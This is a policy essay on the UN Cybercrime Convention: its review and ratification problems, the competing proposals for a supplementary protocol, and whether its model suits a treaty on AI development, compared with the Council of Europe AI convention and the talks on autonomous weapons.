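In *Applying the right lessons from the negotiation and implementation of the UNTOC*, Tennant and Oliveira (2024) note that the drafters of the Cybercrime Convention borrowed extensively from earlier UN conventions against organised crime and corruption, including their approach to international cooperation. Tennant and Oliveira ask which lessons from how states carried out those treaties should be applied to the new convention, especially on review, accountability and outside participation.

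The organised crime convention turned 25 in 2025, and its review system is a poor model. Each state assesses itself, and other states then check the assessment. Marika McAdam, an independent adviser on criminal justice, reports in *Should We Celebrate the UN Convention against Cybercrime?* that states had completed 1 per cent of the reviews by September 2025. McAdam blames politics and a lack of capacity and commitment among governments. Tennant puts much of the blame on the exclusion of outside groups from the working groups. If McAdam is right, admitting those groups would help only a little, because governments would still have to do the reviews. The cybercrime convention may not get even this, since Walker and Oliveira point out that it does not require a review mechanism.

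McAdam's more serious doubt is about how states will behave. Many states passed laws that matched the organised crime convention, yet organised crime flourished and cooperation did not keep up with it. Some governments that have pledged to fight cybercrime also enable and profit from the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where criminals hold trafficked people and make them defraud strangers online. McAdam still favours "cautious celebration" and wants states to join, reasoning that a legal basis helps those that want to cooperate.

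Agreement on a text is weak evidence of success because it commits a government to little. Several states distanced themselves from parts of the convention within minutes of approving it. Nigeria disowned a paragraph on child sexual abuse material, for example, and Cuba said it did not feel bound by certain provisions. Ratification requires more, because a state may have to change its laws and must then deal with requests from governments it dislikes.

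The African Union's own cybersecurity treaty, the Malabo Convention, shows how far ratification can lag behind adoption. The Union adopted it in 2014, but it took nine years to enter into force. In 2025, Chatham House found that only 16 of the 55 members had ratified it. Algeria and Nigeria, which took leading roles in the UN talks, had not.

Negotiators of the UN convention also argued about how many ratifications should bring it into force. Mexico wanted 60, to ensure broad support, and Russia wanted 30, so that it would take effect sooner. They settled on 40. For electronic evidence, which states ratify matters more than how many do. Walker and Oliveira doubted that the countries where the data is stored would join quickly enough to provide the help that others hoped for. The most important of these countries is the United States, and the Trump administration is unlikely to ratify, according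 to Just Security. Unless the United States ratifies, a developing country without an assistance treaty with it will gain no new right to evidence held there.

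## Where the two readings part when applied to AI

In February 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Russian parliament that the convention was the first universal treaty on information security and that Moscow was interested in "achieving similar agreements" on AI regulation, according to TASS's *Russia interested to reach agreements in AI sphere with partners*. Critics of the convention would say this confirms their fears. Its defenders could answer that Russia also started the cybercrime talks and then lost control of the text.

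### Who could start talks

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports 42 in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

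Russia's cybercrime resolution also won 79 votes in 2019, but that was in the full Assembly. It had won 88 to 58 in committee, so the AI text did somewhat worse at the same stage. The AI text also had far fewer sponsors. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors, whereas 46 states co-sponsored the 2019 resolution. Russia can apparently still find close to 80 votes for a UN role in digital policy even when few governments are willing to sponsor the draft.

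The AI resolution would also do much less. It is not binding, excludes military uses and does not open treaty talks. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI and development, and addresses support for the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. One of its 13 paragraphs calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

Most of the recorded objections were about process. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before states had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia denied that it was duplicating existing work, and its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments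 of looking for pretexts to delay decisions. Mexico, which had abstained in the 2019 cybercrime vote, voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue.

Western governments had been much friendlier to the panel. The Assembly created it in August 2025, after months of negotiation led by Spain and Costa Rica, to carry out a decision member states had made the year before. Its 40 members are to write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States and with Tunisia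 and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The EU, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel welcomed the panel.

The sponsor therefore seems to matter a great deal. A Russian proposal for AI treaty talks would probably split the Assembly much as the cybercrime proposal did. The same proposal from Spain and Costa Rica might leave few countries besides the United States opposed, though a vote for a panel that only writes reports is weak evidence of support for binding rules.

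There is demand for some kind of UN action on AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports the Assembly president as saying that 128 delegations raised AI in the September 2026 general debate, up from five in 2022. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, has called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that give its members a fair part in governing AI. If the bloc asked for a negotiating committee, it would probably have enough votes to create one.

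### What a treaty would cover

The cybercrime committee is already discussing AI. When the Assembly adopted the convention in Resolution 79/243, it also told the committee to negotiate a supplementary protocol "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate", in UNODC's wording. Russia had asked for such a protocol at the final drafting session in 2024. Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* describes the mandate as a success for Russia, China and other states. Defenders praise the convention's shorter list of offences, but the mandate requires negotiations that could lengthen it.

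Governments sent in their first proposals for the protocol between June and September 2026, and the committee will consider them in January 2027. The table draws on summaries by Anjum and Abdalla and in Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

| Government | What it wants |
|---|---|
| China | Offences covering terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling, intellectual property and the deliberate spreading of false information with AI |
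| Russia | Offences covering terrorism, extremism, public disorder, historical content, trafficking, inducing suicide, personal data and the criminal use of AI; wider surveillance and undercover powers |
| Brazil | A protocol without offences that lack enough international agreement |
| Ecuador | New offences and rules on digital evidence, with provisions on proportionality and human rights |
| European Union | Evidence of a need first; then only clearly defined offences specific to cyberspace |
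| Norway | No offence where technology makes no material difference to the crime, or where another treaty already covers it |
| United Kingdom | Proof that the convention is insufficient and that other treaties leave a real gap |
| New Zealand | No new duties merely because a technology or threat is new |
| United States | A decision on whether any protocol is needed before discussion of its contents |

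Much of Russia's list consists of offences that negotiators removed from its earlier draft. Russia has also proposed a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts committed through computer systems that cause substantial harm. China had also proposed a false-information offence during the original talks, as The Record reported in *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*, and has now attached it to AI. China would also consider making advertising, technical support and payment companies liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. Depending on the drafting, "technical support" might include the company that runs an AI model.

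The convention already lets states share evidence of any crime that carries four years in prison, but a protocol containing China's false-information offence would make some requests harder to refuse. Suppose a satirist uses AI to make a video of a minister, and the minister's government asks another country for the satirist's account records. Today the second country can refuse if its own law does not treat the video as a crime. If both countries had joined the protocol, both would have a law against spreading falsehoods with AI, and the second country would find it much harder to refuse on that ground. It could still refuse a politically motivated request. A protocol could also extend extradition to the new offence.

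Anjum and Abdalla argue that AI does not by itself turn an act into a new kind of crime. The convention's wording is technology-neutral, so a swindler who clones a relative's voice to get money already commits its fraud offence. They want states to identify conduct that existing law misses before writing new offences. This is a good test, and some AI offences might pass it. Norway objects to offences where technology does not change the "nature, scale, or impact" of the conduct, but software that runs a million tailored scams at once arguably changes the scale.

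The American position is harder to maintain. The United States reasonably argues that a protocol is premature while the convention is untested, but it has already allowed the Assembly to adopt, without a vote, a resolution telling the committee to negotiate one. Propp calls the January meeting another opening for Russia's agenda of information control.

The convention does put obstacles in Russia's way. Under article 62, the Conference of the States Parties cannot consider a protocol for adoption until the convention has at least 60 parties. With three ratifications so far, it needs 57 more. The parties must then try to reach consensus. If they fail, adoption requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A protocol binds only the states that join it.

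But those rules give a vote only to states that have ratified the convention. If exactly 60 had ratified and all attended, 40 could adopt a protocol over the objections of the other 20. Governments that want a narrow treaty therefore have a reason to ratify early, even if they dislike the convention. The United States has a vice-chair on the committee that will draft the protocol, but it will have no vote on adopting it unless it joins the convention.

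The more basic problem for AI is that China and Russia want to punish people who misuse it, but nothing in the summaries of their submissions would require a developer to test a model, report an accident or stop training a system it cannot control. A government could accept every AI offence on the list and still do nothing about the risks from the most advanced models. Supporters could easily present such a protocol as the UN's first binding rules on AI, which might make it harder to get attention for a treaty on AI development.

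### Whether it would bind the leading developers

The convention gives governments powers that many of them already wanted, whereas a treaty to limit advanced AI would constrain the few countries and companies that lead in developing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the amount of computing used to train AI models. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Since the parties would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

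Almost none of the cybercrime convention's mechanisms would be useful in such an agreement. The convention enters into force once any forty states ratify it, but a training limit ratified by forty states would achieve little if the United States and China were not among them. Negotiators could require ratification by named states, but each of those states could then block the treaty from entering into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by 44 listed states, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force three decades later.

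Cheating on an AI treaty could also do more harm. If a party to the cybercrime convention ignores requests for evidence, other countries lose some help with their investigations. If a party to a training limit secretly builds a more capable system, it could gain a military or commercial lead that the others cannot recover. The others would want inspectors and reliable records of chips before they agreed to the limit. The cybercrime convention has no inspectors, and its negotiators never had to solve the problem of verification, so arms control is a better source of precedents.

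A defender of the UN route could reply that an agreement between two countries would not be enough either, because companies could move data centres to states outside it and other governments could build their own. Scher and colleagues' coalition would eventually need wide membership, which the UN is good at securing. This is a fair argument for bringing in the UN later, but a weak one for starting there, because the Assembly can't supply the agreement between the United States and China on which everything else depends.

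Judging by the American objection to the panel, that agreement is far off. The US delegate urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". A government that sees AI this way may well join treaty talks to protect its interests, as the United States did on cybercrime, but it has little reason to accept the result.

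The other difficulty is how long a treaty takes. According to Meduza, Russia presented a draft cybercrime convention in July 2016, at a forum in St Petersburg under the auspices of its security service, the FSB. It sent a full draft to UN members in October 2017, four months after the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was made public. The committee held its first negotiating session in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released. More than nine years after the 2017 draft, the convention is still not in force.

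Drafting took only about two and a half of those years. The rest went to winning a mandate, waiting out the pandemic and collecting ratifications. An AI treaty could move faster than the cybercrime convention if the leading powers backed it, but would probably take longer without them.

Slow negotiations also do less harm to a crime treaty than to one on AI. The Budapest Convention's offence of illegal access dates from 2001 and still describes hacking well enough. A numerical limit on computing would go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If negotiators set the limit at the start of talks as long as these, it would be wrong by the end. They would need a technical body with authority to change it quickly, and governments would have to accept that body's decisions in advance. The cybercrime convention offers no model for this, since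 its amendments bind only the states that ratify them.

### Whether another forum would do better

The Council of Europe, a body outside the UN that produced the Budapest Convention, has already written a binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. The United States has not signed the UN cybercrime convention.

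Its negotiators made large concessions to get it. The United States wanted the treaty to apply mainly to public bodies. Under the compromise, each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them, but for other companies it may choose between applying the same obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. Private companies build the most advanced models, so the treaty is most flexible where one on AI development would need to be strict. Signing has committed the United States to little, and ratification looks unlikely under an administration that objects even to a UN panel of scientists.

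The treaty is also limited by its membership. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, and China took no part in the talks. Their absence made it easier to agree on human rights, and the treaty could spread as the Budapest Convention did, from a core of like-minded states over a quarter of a century. That may be good enough for a treaty on rights in public services, but a treaty limiting frontier development would need China to join much sooner.

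The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, do include the main military powers. They are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. States began informal discussions in 2014, and a formal expert group first met in November 2017, a month after Russia circulated its cybercrime draft. By the end of 2025, the cybercrime talks had produced a treaty, while the weapons talks had produced only a set of non-binding principles.

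The subject of the talks matters here at least as much as the voting rule. The weapons talks ask armed forces to give something up, whereas the cybercrime talks offered police something new. Holdouts in the cybercrime talks also had a reason to compromise, because they knew the committee could fall back on a two-thirds vote. A two-thirds rule in Geneva might have produced a weapons treaty by now, but probably without Russia.

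Votes in the UN General Assembly show the same pattern. In December 2024 it backed further consultations on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A year later it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 118 to 9. France, Israel, North Korea and Russia were among the nine, according to the United Nations summary. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States joined Russia in opposing resolutions on military AI, although these only urged states to discuss the dangers and devise safeguards. Russia favours binding UN rules where they would strengthen control over information, but is much less keen on rules for its own weapons. In a statement to the UN, it said the cybercrime convention makes it more important to build a "comprehensive international legal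 framework" for information technology.

Supporters of a weapons treaty could leave the Geneva talks and negotiate without the objectors, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the resulting ban, yet it made landmines harder to justify and reduced their use for many years. A treaty against autonomous weapons might work similarly, because a stigma can affect governments that never sign. A limit on training advanced AI seems unlikely to work this way, because if the countries where the leading companies operate stayed out, those companies could carry on as before.
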